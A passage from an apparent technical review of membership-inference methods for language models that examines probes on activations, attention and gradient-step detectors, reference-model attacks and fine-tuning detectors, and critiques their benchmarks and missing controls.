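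Tan's group does not report running the same texts through the model as it was before fine-tuning and fitting a new detector on those activations. Neither half of the texts was in that model's training data, so the AUC should be 0.5. Anyone using NART should run this control first, since it requires no additional training of the language model.

The triplet network also contributes less to performance than its role in the design suggests. With 200 labelled texts from ArXivTection, logistic regression on the same activations had AUCs of 0.946 to 0.962, and a small neural network reached 0.978 to 0.993. The triplet network has a clear advantage only with very few labels. With 50 labelled texts, the AUCs for logistic regression fell to between 0.849 and 0.902. A tester with a few hundred labelled texts could start with logistic regression, which is easier to inspect.

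### NART on pre-trained models

Models as their developers released them are a more demanding test than fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning concentrates exposure. Tan and colleagues took 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples from each of three corpora. They used Pythia-12B for the Pile and MIMIR, and DCLM-1B, which has 1.4 billion parameters, for DCLM. The results below use all neurons.

| Test set | AUC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
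| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pile | 0.923 | 91.1% | 68.3% | 18.8% |
| MIMIR | 0.955 | 93.1% | 80.2% | 30.5% |
| DCLM | 0.974 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 38.6% |

HistFE did slightly better on MIMIR and DCLM, with AUCs of 0.967 and 0.988. The group attributes the gap between these results and those on fine-tuned models to weaker memorisation, because a model usually sees each pre-training text only once.

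Even taken at face value, the Pile result would not support many accusations. If one in ten disputed texts were a member, about a third of the texts flagged at a 1% false-positive rate would be non-members. The 1% rate is itself uncertain because the usual three-to-one split leaves 250 non-members in the test set, and the threshold depends on two or three of them.

The AUCs are far higher than one would expect from the rest of the literature. Wang and colleagues found no output score significantly above chance on their clean split of the Pile, though they tested Pythia models only up to 2.8 billion parameters. LUMIA's probes of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly scored between 0.57 and 0.60 on MIMIR's loosely filtered texts. Dai and colleagues' linear probes reached at most 0.605 on held-out post-training data.

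The most informative comparison comes from the insertion experiment of Banaei and colleagues. For documents inserted once, they compared the probability under their model with the probability under its twin, the official run without the insertions. Even with this twin, which no real tester has, the comparison had an AUC of only 0.767 and caught 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, or 8.8% after they standardised each token's probability. NART, without a twin, has an AUC of 0.923 on the Pile and catches 18.8% of members at the same false-positive rate.

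The gap is large enough that a difference between the two groups of texts is the more likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that NART is wrong. Pythia-12B is larger and may memorise more, some Pile documents have many copies, and activations could hold a trace that doesn't show up in the probabilities. Tan's group reports no blind baselines for these corpora, only for the three sets where a random split already makes a difference in wording unlikely.

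Such a difference could enter in several places. MIMIR's filters remove ordinary non-members and leave unusual ones, and the paper does not specify which filter it used. Even the Pile's official split is uneven for Pythia models trained on the deduplicated data, because the developers deduplicated only the training portion, as Wang and colleagues point out. For DCLM, non-members need to pass the same quality filter as the training data, and the paper does not specify where its test examples came from.

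The results also point this way. The highest AUC belongs to the smallest model, DCLM-1B, although larger models generally memorise more. The error rates on the Pile are unusual too. If scores in both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.923 would catch about 77% of members at a 10% false-positive rate and 38% at 1%. NART caught 91% and 19%. This would happen if most members shared some recognisable feature, perhaps source or formatting, that about a tenth of non-members also had. Familiarity from a single reading would more likely vary by degree.

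No independent group appears to have replicated either detector or published a reply, and Tan's group did not compare NART with NA-PDD or LUMIA. A tester could fit and test both detectors on the checkpoint split of Wang and colleagues, using the Pythia model saved at that checkpoint. If NART still had an AUC near 0.9, that would be the strongest evidence so far that activations reveal ordinary pre-training data.

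## Detectors that use attention, layer-to-layer change and gradient steps

Some detectors measure how a model processes a text instead of classifying a vector stored at one layer. They record how much each token's hidden state changes between layers, how the model distributes its attention, or what happens after a small training step that makes the text less likely. Attention heads are parallel units inside an attention block. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each position.

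Research on memorised passages gives some reason to look for traces in these places, although it concerns only passages that a model can recite.

### Traces of passages a model can recite

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-Neo 125M the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs and made an error within about ten tokens for 12,422 others. The researchers then took samples from both groups and computed their gradients, which show how a training step on a text would change each weight. The reproduced paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers.

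One head in layer 1 gave most of its attention to the rarest tokens in a paragraph. Rare tokens also affected recitation. In one case, replacing the word "email" in the prompt shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens. The group could make the model forget recited paragraphs by adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, but adjusting a random 0.1% did not work. They suggested that a classifier trained on activations or gradients might detect when a model is about to recite.

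Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families. They disabled one attention head at a time and measured how much of each recited passage changed. The most important fifth of heads overlapped by 58% to 97% on average for passages from the same domain, such as code, and by 14% to 52% on average between domains. The overlap for heads picked at random was 11%. Fewer than 5% of heads were important in every domain, and in Pythia-12B none were. The important heads were distributed across the layers similarly in models of the same family, but differently in other families. A tester should therefore expect to refit an attention-based detector for each model, and perhaps for each kind of text.

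Studies disagree about which layers matter for memorisation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts work that points to early layers with work that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. It is also unclear how much attention weights must change for a model to memorise a text. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a small model with frozen attention heads still memorised about 80% as many tokens as an unrestricted one when a sequence recurred every 10,000 training examples. When the sequence recurred every 50,000 examples, the model with frozen heads memorised nothing verbatim.

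None of this shows that a text seen once leaves a similar trace. Stoehr and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both compared recited training texts with other training texts. A text that the model saw once would usually be among the other texts, which lacked the distinctive pattern. Stoehr and colleagues state that they did not study membership.

A model also usually has to see a text repeatedly before it can recite it. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on data with texts inserted a set number of times. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages inserted four times had a measurably lower loss, but a difference in word-for-word recall appeared only at 16 copies. A smaller model that saw inserted texts only during the first quarter of training no longer showed memorisation of them at the end. A text seen once, early in training, could therefore leave a much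 weaker trace than a passage the model can recite, or no trace at all, so detectors need to be tested directly on such texts.

### memTrace: statistics from every layer

memTrace, which Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, introduced, runs a text through the model once and summarises the computation with five families of features:

| Family | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
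| Change between layers | Distance and cosine similarity between a token's hidden states at consecutive layers |
| Predictions at each layer | Entropy, probability of the top token and its lead over the runner-up |
| Attention | How concentrated each head's weights are, and how far back they reach |
| Growth of context | How far the average hidden state moves as each token is added |
| Position | Similarity of the first and last tokens; variation in confidence around chosen positions |

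The distance between layers is

$$\lVert h_t^{(\ell+1)}-h_t^{(\ell)}\rVert_2,$$

which is the size of what layer ℓ+1 adds to the residual stream for token *t*. For each transition, memTrace keeps the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over the text, and the positions of the minimum and maximum. None of the listed features uses the probability of the token that actually comes next, so memTrace does not simply repeat the loss.

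A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classifies the resulting list of numbers. Makhija and colleagues fit it on 80% of the labelled texts and test it on the rest. They tried it on WikiMIA, BookMIA and several sources from MIMIR, using MIMIR's loose overlap filter. These are some of the AUCs:

| Test set | Pythia-70M | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | LLaMA-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
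| MIMIR, Wikipedia | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| MIMIR, biomedical papers | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| MIMIR, Hacker News | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| MIMIR, GitHub | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| WikiMIA | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| BookMIA | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The paper's abstract gives an average AUC of 0.85, but the 42 results in its main comparison, which covers seven models, average 0.83. They average 0.90 on the two date-split sets and 0.79 on MIMIR. The date-split results are weak evidence that the method detects membership, because blind classifiers reach similar or higher AUCs on those sets.

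The MIMIR results look much more impressive. On Wikipedia text, all the output scores are between 0.47 and 0.54, and LUMIA's probes reached only 0.57 with a larger Pythia model under the same filter. But the LLaMA results are a serious problem. MIMIR's labels record which texts were in the training portion of the Pile, and LLaMA did not train on that portion. Its training mix has no biomedical-paper or Hacker News component, and its copy of Wikipedia dates from 2022, so that copy should include articles from both halves of the Pile's split. If memTrace detected membership, its AUC for LLaMA on these sources should be close to 0.5. Instead, LLaMA has the highest AUC of all seven models on Wikipedia, Hacker News and GitHub.

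Something other than training must therefore separate the two groups, at least for LLaMA, and it probably contributes to the results for the other models too. One possibility is text length. A token can spread its attention over more positions late in a text than early on, so attention entropy tends to rise with length, and the positions of the minima and maxima can also shift. LUMIA averages hidden states over all tokens, which makes length harder to detect. A difference in vocabulary is less likely, because MIA-Tuner, which fine-tunes a model on labelled texts to classify them as seen or unseen, also stayed near 0.5 on MIMIR's Wikipedia texts. A classifier that receives only the number of tokens would be a simple first check for the effect of length.

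Makhija's group ran no blind baseline. Their main control was the choice of MIMIR filter, and they confirmed that a stricter filter makes detection easier. With Pythia-6.9B, the AUC on GitHub rose from 0.77 to 0.85. The comparison with output scores is also uneven, because they trained the forest on labelled members and non-members, while perplexity, Min-K%, zlib and the neighbour score used no labels. MIA-Tuner and another method that fine-tunes the model also received extra data, but nobody fitted the same forest to output statistics alone.

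The group found that the entropy of the model's predictions varied more from token to token on members. They suggest that the model becomes very confident at a few familiar points in a text. Some heads also concentrated their attention more on members. Features from the middle layers gave the highest AUC when the forest used one layer at a time, but its decision rules combined early, middle and late layers. The group did not remove whole families of features to measure each one's contribution, and the LLaMA results leave it unclear whether any of these differences come from training.

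The classifier rarely recognised near-copies. MIMIR includes versions of its texts in which BERT replaced about 15% of the tokens, and the classifier flagged only 13% to 27% of those made from members. It would therefore be of little help to benchmark maintainers worried about reworded questions.

### AttenMIA: how attention changes

Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) use only attention weights in *AttenMIA*. They expect training on a text to make the model's attention to it sharper and more consistent across layers. They also expect a small edit to disturb attention differently on a text from the training data than on an unseen one, since the edited version no longer matches what the model saw.

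Their "transitional" features compare each head's attention weights with those of the head that has the same number in the next layer. They measure the correlation between the two sets of weights, the size of the difference, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They also track the average position that a token attends to:

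$$c_i^{\ell,h}=\sum_j j\,A_{ij}^{\ell,h},$$

where $A_{ij}^{\ell,h}$ is the weight that head *h* in layer ℓ gives to token *j* when processing token *i*. If the token at position 5 splits its attention equally between positions 1 and 5, the average is 3. If the matching head in the next layer puts all its weight on position 5, the average becomes 5, a drift of 2. The pairing is arbitrary because heads within a layer have no natural order. It is the same for every text, so the features can still separate two groups, but they don't measure whether one mechanism behaves consistently from layer to layer.

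The "perturbed" features measure how far each head's attention shifts when tokens are deleted or replaced, or when an unrelated non-member is put in front of the text. A small neural network classifies the features.

The paper contradicts itself on how the edits should affect members. It first predicts and plots larger shifts for them, but later describes them as more stable. Research on recitation does not settle which is right, since Stoehr's group found recited passages harder to disrupt by changing a token, while Chen and colleagues found them more sensitive to noise added to the hidden states. The classifier learns the direction of the difference from labels, so it could succeed in either case, and its success does not confirm either explanation.

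On the shortest WikiMIA passages, both versions averaged an AUC of about 0.99 across five models with 6.9 to 66 billion parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, the transitional version caught 87% of members and the perturbed version 84%, against 17.5% for ReCaLL, the best score based on model outputs. A classifier given only the text reaches a similar AUC on WikiMIA, so these results don't show that attention reveals membership. Detection was worse on longer passages, where the transitional version caught 49% of members. Zaree's group thinks this is because memorisation is more concentrated in short texts, but another possible reason is that WikiMIA has far fewer long passages for training a classifier.

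These are the MIMIR results for Pythia-6.9B, using the perturbed features:

| Source | AUC, perplexity | AUC, AttenMIA | TPR at 1% FPR, perplexity | TPR at 1% FPR, AttenMIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 0.88 | 1.00 | 48.8% | 95.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.86 | 1.00 | 42.7% | 99.3% |
| Biomedical papers | 0.70 | 0.97 | 2.0% | 63.7% |
| arXiv | 0.66 | 0.94 | 10.4% | 55.4% |
| Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.73 | 3.2% | 20.7% |
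| Hacker News | 0.60 | 0.72 | 5.6% | 18.9% |
| General web text | 0.54 | 0.71 | 5.6% | 6.3% |

The paper does not specify which MIMIR filter it used, but the perplexity results suggest a strict one. On GitHub, perplexity does as well in this paper as Duan and colleagues' loss score did under the strictest filter, and far better than that score did without one. AttenMIA also does best on the same four sources where LUMIA's probes did best under the strict filter. Both methods have probably learned in part to recognise the unusual non-members that the filter leaves.

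Two further results fit this explanation. Deduplicating Pythia's training data should weaken memorisation, but AttenMIA's AUC on GitHub stayed at 0.99 with the perturbed features. Zaree's group concludes that deduplication is a poor defence, although a detector that responds to differences between the texts would give the same result. The average AUC also rose only from 0.83 to 0.87 as model size increased from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

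The group reports no blind baseline on either benchmark. It fitted AttenMIA on four-fifths of the labelled texts, while most of the output scores used no labels. ReCaLL needs some known non-members for its prefix but does not fit a classifier.

The researchers tested AttenMIA without the benchmark labels by using text generated by GPT-2. They prompted the model with short openings of web pages and measured how closely its continuations matched the real ones. AttenMIA's score had a correlation of 0.48 with this similarity, compared with 0.32 for the best output-based score. The researchers calculated the correlation only on the 1,000 most similar and 1,000 least similar continuations, which tends to inflate it. Their examples of success are an alphabetical list of countries and a standard website footer. Models recite repeated text of this kind, so the result has little bearing on a novel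 that appears once in the training data.

### Gradient steps

G-Drift, the method that Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, propose, briefly changes the model. For a question *x* and the first token *y* of its answer, it takes one step that makes the answer less likely:

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta;x,y),\qquad \eta=0.01.$$

Here θ denotes all the model's weights and *L* is the loss on *y*. This step adds the gradient, which ordinary training would subtract, so it works like a small amount of unlearning.

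The method records three numbers before the step and again after it: the loss on *y*, the model's score for *y* before softmax, and the projection $h\cdot v$ of the last hidden state onto a fixed random direction *v*. The seventh number is the distance the hidden state moved. Logistic regression classifies the text using these seven numbers. The tester restores the original weights before testing the next text.

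There is a simple reason to expect members to respond less. For a small step,

$$L(\theta')\approx L(\theta)+\eta\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

so the loss rises more when the gradient is large. The gradient with respect to the correct token's raw score is $p-1$, where *p* is the probability of that token. Its size is 0.1 for an answer with probability 0.9 and 0.9 for one with probability 0.1. A well-learned answer should therefore usually move less, but the original loss already contains much of this information.

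Ranjan's group reports smaller drift for memorised samples in the abstract but stronger drift in the introduction. In the group's measurements, the average changes in loss, raw score and hidden state are slightly larger for members than for non-members. Only the change in the random projection is clearly smaller, at 0.33 for members against 0.51 for non-members after rescaling.

The group tested G-Drift on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from each of three sets, using three models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters. AUCs ranged from 0.90 to almost 1. Removing features shows how little the gradient step contributes on the WikiMIA questions:

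| Features used | Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Only the three from before the step | 0.950 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Only the four from after the step | 0.934 | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| All except the two projections | 0.904 | 0.934 | 0.938 |

The three features in the second row come from one ordinary run of the model, two of them from its output. The step adds about 0.01 to the AUC.

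The choice of non-members is a bigger problem. The group fine-tuned each model on the members to make it memorise them. The non-members were questions about events after the model's training, or questions paired with plausible but wrong answers. Even before fine-tuning, a model may well prefer "Paris" to a wrong answer for the capital of France. An appendix instead describes the non-members as similar question-and-answer pairs and narrative excerpts from books. The excerpts would be easy to tell from questions by format alone. The group ran no blind baseline and, like NART's group, does not report testing the same texts on the models before fine-tuning.

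According to the appendix, the paper also fits a logistic regression to the output scores, using the same labelled split. With one score per text, that regression can only set a direction and a threshold, while G-Drift combines seven numbers. The perplexity AUCs of 0.50 to 0.62 are surprisingly low, given that the models had been trained to memorise these facts and that the loss on the answer is one of G-Drift's own features. The paper reports no true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, and its test sets, with about 100 non-members each, are too small to measure one reliably.

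The published procedure runs the model forward three times and backward once for each text. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so each text takes about as long as five forward passes, plus the time to change and restore every weight. For a model with 4 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, the weights, their saved copy and the gradients take about 24 GB, not counting activations. A tester also can't process texts in batches, because each text needs its own weight update.

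Calculating a gradient without updating the model needs less compute than taking a full gradient step. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GDS, which attaches small LoRA matrices to the model and summarises the size, location and concentration of their gradients. GDS reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96 on WikiMIA and 0.99 on BookMIA, but classifiers that use only the text also do well on both sets. With OPT-6.7B on BookMIA, perplexity had an AUC of 0.23, meaning the supposed members were harder for the model to predict than the newer books. GDS still scored 0.99, which is hard to explain by familiarity with the members.

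### What each method needs

All four methods need white-box access and labelled texts. For a text of 512 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 268 million attention weights, which take up half a gigabyte at 16-bit precision, so a tester should summarise each text's weights before processing the next text. Fast implementations of attention usually don't return these weights, so the tester also has to switch to a slower one.

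| Method | Access | Compute per text | Labelled texts used for fitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| memTrace | Hidden states, attention weights and predictions at every layer | One forward pass | About 1,600 per MIMIR source |
| AttenMIA | Attention weights of every head | One forward pass, or four for all three edits | Four-fifths of each test set |
| G-Drift | Hidden states, outputs and gradients; ability to change the weights | Three forward passes, one backward pass, an update and a reset | 700, plus 100 to choose settings |
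| GDS | Gradients of added LoRA matrices | One forward and one backward pass | Labelled members and non-members |

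## Comparing a probe with detectors that use only the output

Reading activations, attention weights or gradients requires white-box access and usually more computation than a loss score does. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the internals add, and according to a well-known theorem they add nothing.

### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derive the best possible test for someone who knows all of a model's weights θ. They assume that training is random and arrives at a given set of weights with probability

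$$P(\theta\mid z_1,\ldots,z_n)\propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\ell(\theta,z_i)\Bigr).$$

Here $\ell(\theta,z_i)$ is the loss on example *i*, and $m_i$ is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. The temperature *T* controls how random training is. They also assume that each example is a member with the same probability λ, independently of the others.

Under these assumptions, each member contributes one factor, $e^{-\ell/T}$. To test $z_1$, one compares how likely the observed weights are with and without $z_1$ in the training set. The factors for the other examples cancel, which leaves the factor for $z_1$ and a normalising constant. For any given set of other training examples, the result is

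$$P(m_1=1\mid\theta,z_1)=\sigma\Bigl(\frac{\tau(z_1)-\ell(\theta,z_1)}{T}+\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\Bigr),$$

where σ is the logistic function and $\tau(z_1)$ is roughly the loss that models trained without $z_1$ would have on it. The full theorem averages this over the possible sets of other examples. The weights matter only through the loss, so access to them should not help.

Suppose that half of all candidates are members and *T* is 1. If a text has a total loss of 40 nats, and models that never saw it typically have a loss of 43, the probability that it is a member is σ(3), or 95%. If a second text has a loss of 20, and models that never saw it typically have the same loss, its probability is only 50%, although the model predicts it far better than the first. If *T* is 10, the first text's probability falls to 57%.

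The theorem therefore justifies using one loss threshold for all texts only if τ is the same for every text. Nobody can compute τ exactly for a large model, so detectors estimate it using reference models, zlib or neighbouring texts. Hidden states reflect how difficult a text is, so even if the theorem holds, a classifier that combines them with the loss could do better than the loss alone just by estimating τ more accurately.

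*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites this result as one reason for considering only black-box attacks.

### The reply from Suri, Zhang and Evans

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that the assumed distribution of weights fits a special training method, which adds carefully scaled noise and shrinks the learning rate towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes discrete steps, keeps the learning rate well above zero and stops after a finite number of steps.

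They derive the distribution for ordinary gradient descent near a minimum of the loss. The best score then contains the loss and several further terms, of which two matter in practice:

$$\lVert H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_1)\rVert^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigl(H^{-1}\nabla L_0\bigr)\cdot\bigl(H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_1)\bigr).$$

$L_0$ is the loss on the rest of the training data, and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives describing how the loss curves around the current weights. The first term measures how far the example would push the weights, and the second measures whether it would push them in the same direction as the other data. Computing either term requires the weights. The derivation has its own assumptions, including that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and that removing one example changes neither the curvature nor the final loss.

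The group built an attack from this score and tested it on small models. For a two-layer network on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, the attack had an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.531 for the loss and 0.644 for LiRA, an attack that compares the model with many reference models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the new attack caught 13.7% of members, while LiRA caught 4.7%. The new attack's lead was negligible on clothing images (0.594 against 0.578), and LiRA did better on handwritten digits (0.568 against 0.542).

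The attack also requires knowing every other training record, and it performs much worse without that knowledge. But the knowledge doesn't fully explain its success. On a smaller version of the shopping data, the attack reached 0.791, while a loss-based attack with the same knowledge reached 0.737.

This refutes the claim that the loss is always enough, but it is little help to someone choosing a probe, because the extra information is in gradients and curvature, not activations. Suri and colleagues themselves cite earlier experiments in which access to parameters brought negligible gains. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 billion billion entries, so a tester could only approximate it.

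Neither theory describes language-model pre-training well, so only experiments can settle whether activations help. The original theorem assumes a distribution that does not depend on the order of the training data. But Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that examples seen later in training tend to be easier to detect.

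### What hidden states contain that probabilities do not

At the final layer, a probe differs less from an output-only detector than it seems to. The readout turns the rescaled hidden state into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. If the state has 4,096 coordinates and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the logits normally determine the rescaled state completely. Anyone with the unembedding matrix and the full list of probabilities could calculate it. Even without the matrix, an outsider who can see the logits can recover the rescaled state up to a rotation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this to build a detector in *Pandora's White-Box*.

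The full output probabilities preserve almost all the information in the final hidden state except its length, which the rescaling removes. But the loss uses only one of the 50,000 probabilities at each position, the one for the actual next token. A final-layer probe therefore has an advantage over the loss mainly because it uses more of the same prediction. A probe on an earlier layer can also use information that later layers overwrite before the readout.

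A probe can also miss information that the loss contains. The hidden state at each position produces a prediction for the next token, and the loss compares that prediction with the token that actually follows. Averaging the hidden states discards this pairing. Suppose the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 in state A, and the reverse in state B. If "tea" follows A and "coffee" follows B, the average loss is 0.11. If the words are swapped, the average loss is 2.30, but the average of the two states is the same. In a real model, a surprising token also affects later states, so the average may retain some trace of the surprise, but this isn't guaranteed.

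The pairing matters because tokens differ in how much they reveal. *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (2025) compares each token's loss with a reference model's loss on the same token and finds that a text's membership signal builds up over many tokens, some contributing much more than others. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) finds that the signal in fine-tuned models is clearest where the model's top guess is wrong. Where the guess is right, the base model usually gives the correct token a high probability too, so comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model reveals little.

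In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B for three passes over 10,000 educational texts. The average loss fell by 0.393 nats per token on members and by 0.331 on unseen texts from the same source. The largest drops were equally common in both groups, probably because they came from terms that recur throughout the source. The groups differed most on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did. Loss on these tokens rose slightly less for members. A probe on averaged hidden states cannot directly make this token-by-token comparison.

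Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on competition problems, then compared a probe with a score based on the loss. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 depending on the layer, while the loss-based score reached 0.61. They concluded that probing for a yes-or-no label was too coarse and turned to measures computed for each token.

### Giving both kinds of detector the same labels

Most published comparisons favour the probe in a different way, because only the probe is trained on labels. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, for example, fit their probes on about 1,600 labelled texts per test set and compare them with loss, Min-K% and zlib scores, which don't use labels. Training on labels lets a classifier find the useful features, combine weak signals and pick up any difference in date or format between seen and unseen texts. If the probe has a higher AUC, the advantage may therefore come from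 the activations or simply from the labels.

The missing control is a classifier that gets the same labels but sees only outputs. A tester could build one as follows:

1. For each text, record the log-probability of every actual token, its rank among the alternatives and the entropy of the model's prediction.
2. Summarise each series by its mean, standard deviation and several percentiles. Add Min-K% at several values of K and, if a reference model is available, the same summaries of the difference in loss.
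3. Fit the same type of classifier as the probe, on the same texts, and choose its settings on the same validation set.
4. Fit a third classifier on the output features and hidden states together, and a fourth on the text alone.
5. Score the same held-out texts with all four. Resample those texts many times to see how much the differences in AUC vary.

The most useful comparison is between the combined classifier and the one that uses only output features. If adding hidden states doesn't raise the AUC, the tester gains nothing from white-box access. If the AUC rises, the text-only classifier helps show whether the gain could come from differences in subject or date between members and non-members. With 1,000 of each in the test set, a gain of 0.05 would be convincing, but 0.01 would be too small.

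No published study appears to have run this control for a probe on hidden states. Ranjan and colleagues fitted a regression to output scores using the same labels as for their gradient-step detector, but apparently used only one score at a time. *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs* (2025) introduces VeilProbe, which trains a classifier on features of generated text using a few labeled samples. It shows that output-based detectors can also learn from labels, but doesn't compare them with probes on hidden states.

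*Pandora's White-Box* comes closest to this comparison. Wang and colleagues gave their classifiers 10,000 sequences from the training portion of the Pile and 10,000 from the held-out portion. Two classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used the size of the loss gradient at each layer, which requires white-box access. Another detector learned from the same kind of labels but needed only logits. At a 0.5% false-positive rate on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the neural network caught 22% of the training sequences, while a detector using only the loss caught 0.25%. The logit-based detector was competitive with the white-box ones at low false-positive rates.

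Much of the advantage over the plain loss may therefore come from training on labels rather than from white-box access. The experiment used gradients, though, so it can't show how hidden states would compare. All the trained classifiers could also have learned some difference between the two portions of the Pile, such as the uneven deduplication described earlier.

### Attacks with reference models

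The most direct way to estimate τ is to train models without the disputed text and measure their loss on it. LiRA does this and also trains a second set of reference models with the text. It then checks which set's losses the target model's loss fits better.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of C4, a collection of web text. Because the members were chosen at random, attacks could not use date or style to identify them. When models were trained for a single pass over an amount of data suited to their size, attacks using 128 reference models had an AUC between 0.547 and 0.699. The 85-million-parameter model had the highest AUC and the largest model had one of the lowest, so the AUC did not rise steadily with size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

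These results are a useful benchmark because few testers can afford even one reference model of the right kind. If a loss-based method uses less compute and still reports an AUC of 0.9 on texts seen once, the result deserves suspicion. The benchmark does not strictly apply to activations, which could contain information that the loss doesn't, or to much larger models. But an AUC of 0.9 from a probe would still need strong evidence that the members and non-members do not differ in some way other than membership.

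Detection is much more accurate when the model has trained on a text more than once. A 44-million-parameter model trained once on its full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620. Training it twice on half of that data instead, for the same total amount of training, raised the AUC to 0.744.

*(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer reference models. It improves on RMIA, which measures how much more probable a text is under the target model than under the reference models, then counts how many comparison texts show a smaller increase. InfoRMIA replaces this count with an average difference in bits, so scores no longer tie. On GPT-2 models trained on news articles, with four reference models, the AUC hardly changed (0.877 to 0.878), but the share of training texts detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 12.0%.

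In Tao and Shokri's experiments on fine-tuned models, the AUC on the news articles was 0.843 after one pass and 0.945 after four. They also developed a version that scores each token separately, using the other words in the vocabulary for comparison. Averaging those scores gave 0.836 and 0.942, so scoring by token did not improve decisions about whole texts. The token scores do show which words the model has memorised, which is useful to an auditor looking for leaked names.

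For pre-trained models, they use a checkpoint of Pythia-160M saved after one training step as the only reference. They report the best results among the methods they tested on MIMIR. But after one step, a model gives nearly equal probability to every token, so it contains almost no information about how difficult a text is. The score in effect compares the actual token's log-probability with the average over the vocabulary, which makes it similar to Min-K%++.

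### Detectors for fine-tuned models

The tester of a fine-tuned model often already has an excellent reference in the base model the developer started from. *Pandora's White-Box* reports near-perfect detection using the ratio of the two models' losses on a text, without training a classifier.

The window-based method, WBC, uses the same two models but reduces the influence of extreme tokens. It slides windows of several lengths along the text. A window counts as evidence of membership if the fine-tuned model's loss there is lower than the base model's, and the score is the share of windows that meet this condition. The table uses invented reductions in loss for two eight-token texts to show why this can help.

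| Text | Reduction in loss at each token | Average | Three-token windows voting "member" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15 | 6 of 6 |
| Non-member | −0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 4.0, −0.1, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.44 | 3 of 6 |

One technical term that the model learned from other texts gives the non-member the higher average, but the term can affect only three windows. Across eleven datasets, WBC had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest of thirteen other methods. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2%.

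Chen and colleagues attribute this to memorisation concentrated in short stretches of text. Yet in their measurements, extreme tokens were scattered almost at random and were no more clustered in members than in non-members. Limiting each outlier's influence probably explains more of the gain than memorised phrases do.

PopQuiz, which Chen, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), needs only the model's answers. GPT-4 writes four multiple-choice questions about each text, and the method classifies the text as a member of the training data if the model gets at least two right. The group fine-tuned six models on half of each of four datasets, most of which were collected after the models' training cutoffs. PopQuiz had an average AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.667 for three other methods. It therefore beat at least one detector that used labels, a classifier trained on output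 features.

The two-out-of-four rule is far too lenient to support an accusation, because a model that guesses at random among four options per question passes 26% of the time. The quiz also tests knowledge of facts rather than exposure to a particular text, so a model that had read only reviews of a novel might pass a quiz on its plot. The experiment avoids much of this problem by using new or synthetic material, but an author whose book has been discussed online for years cannot do the same.

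### Sampling text, with or without further training

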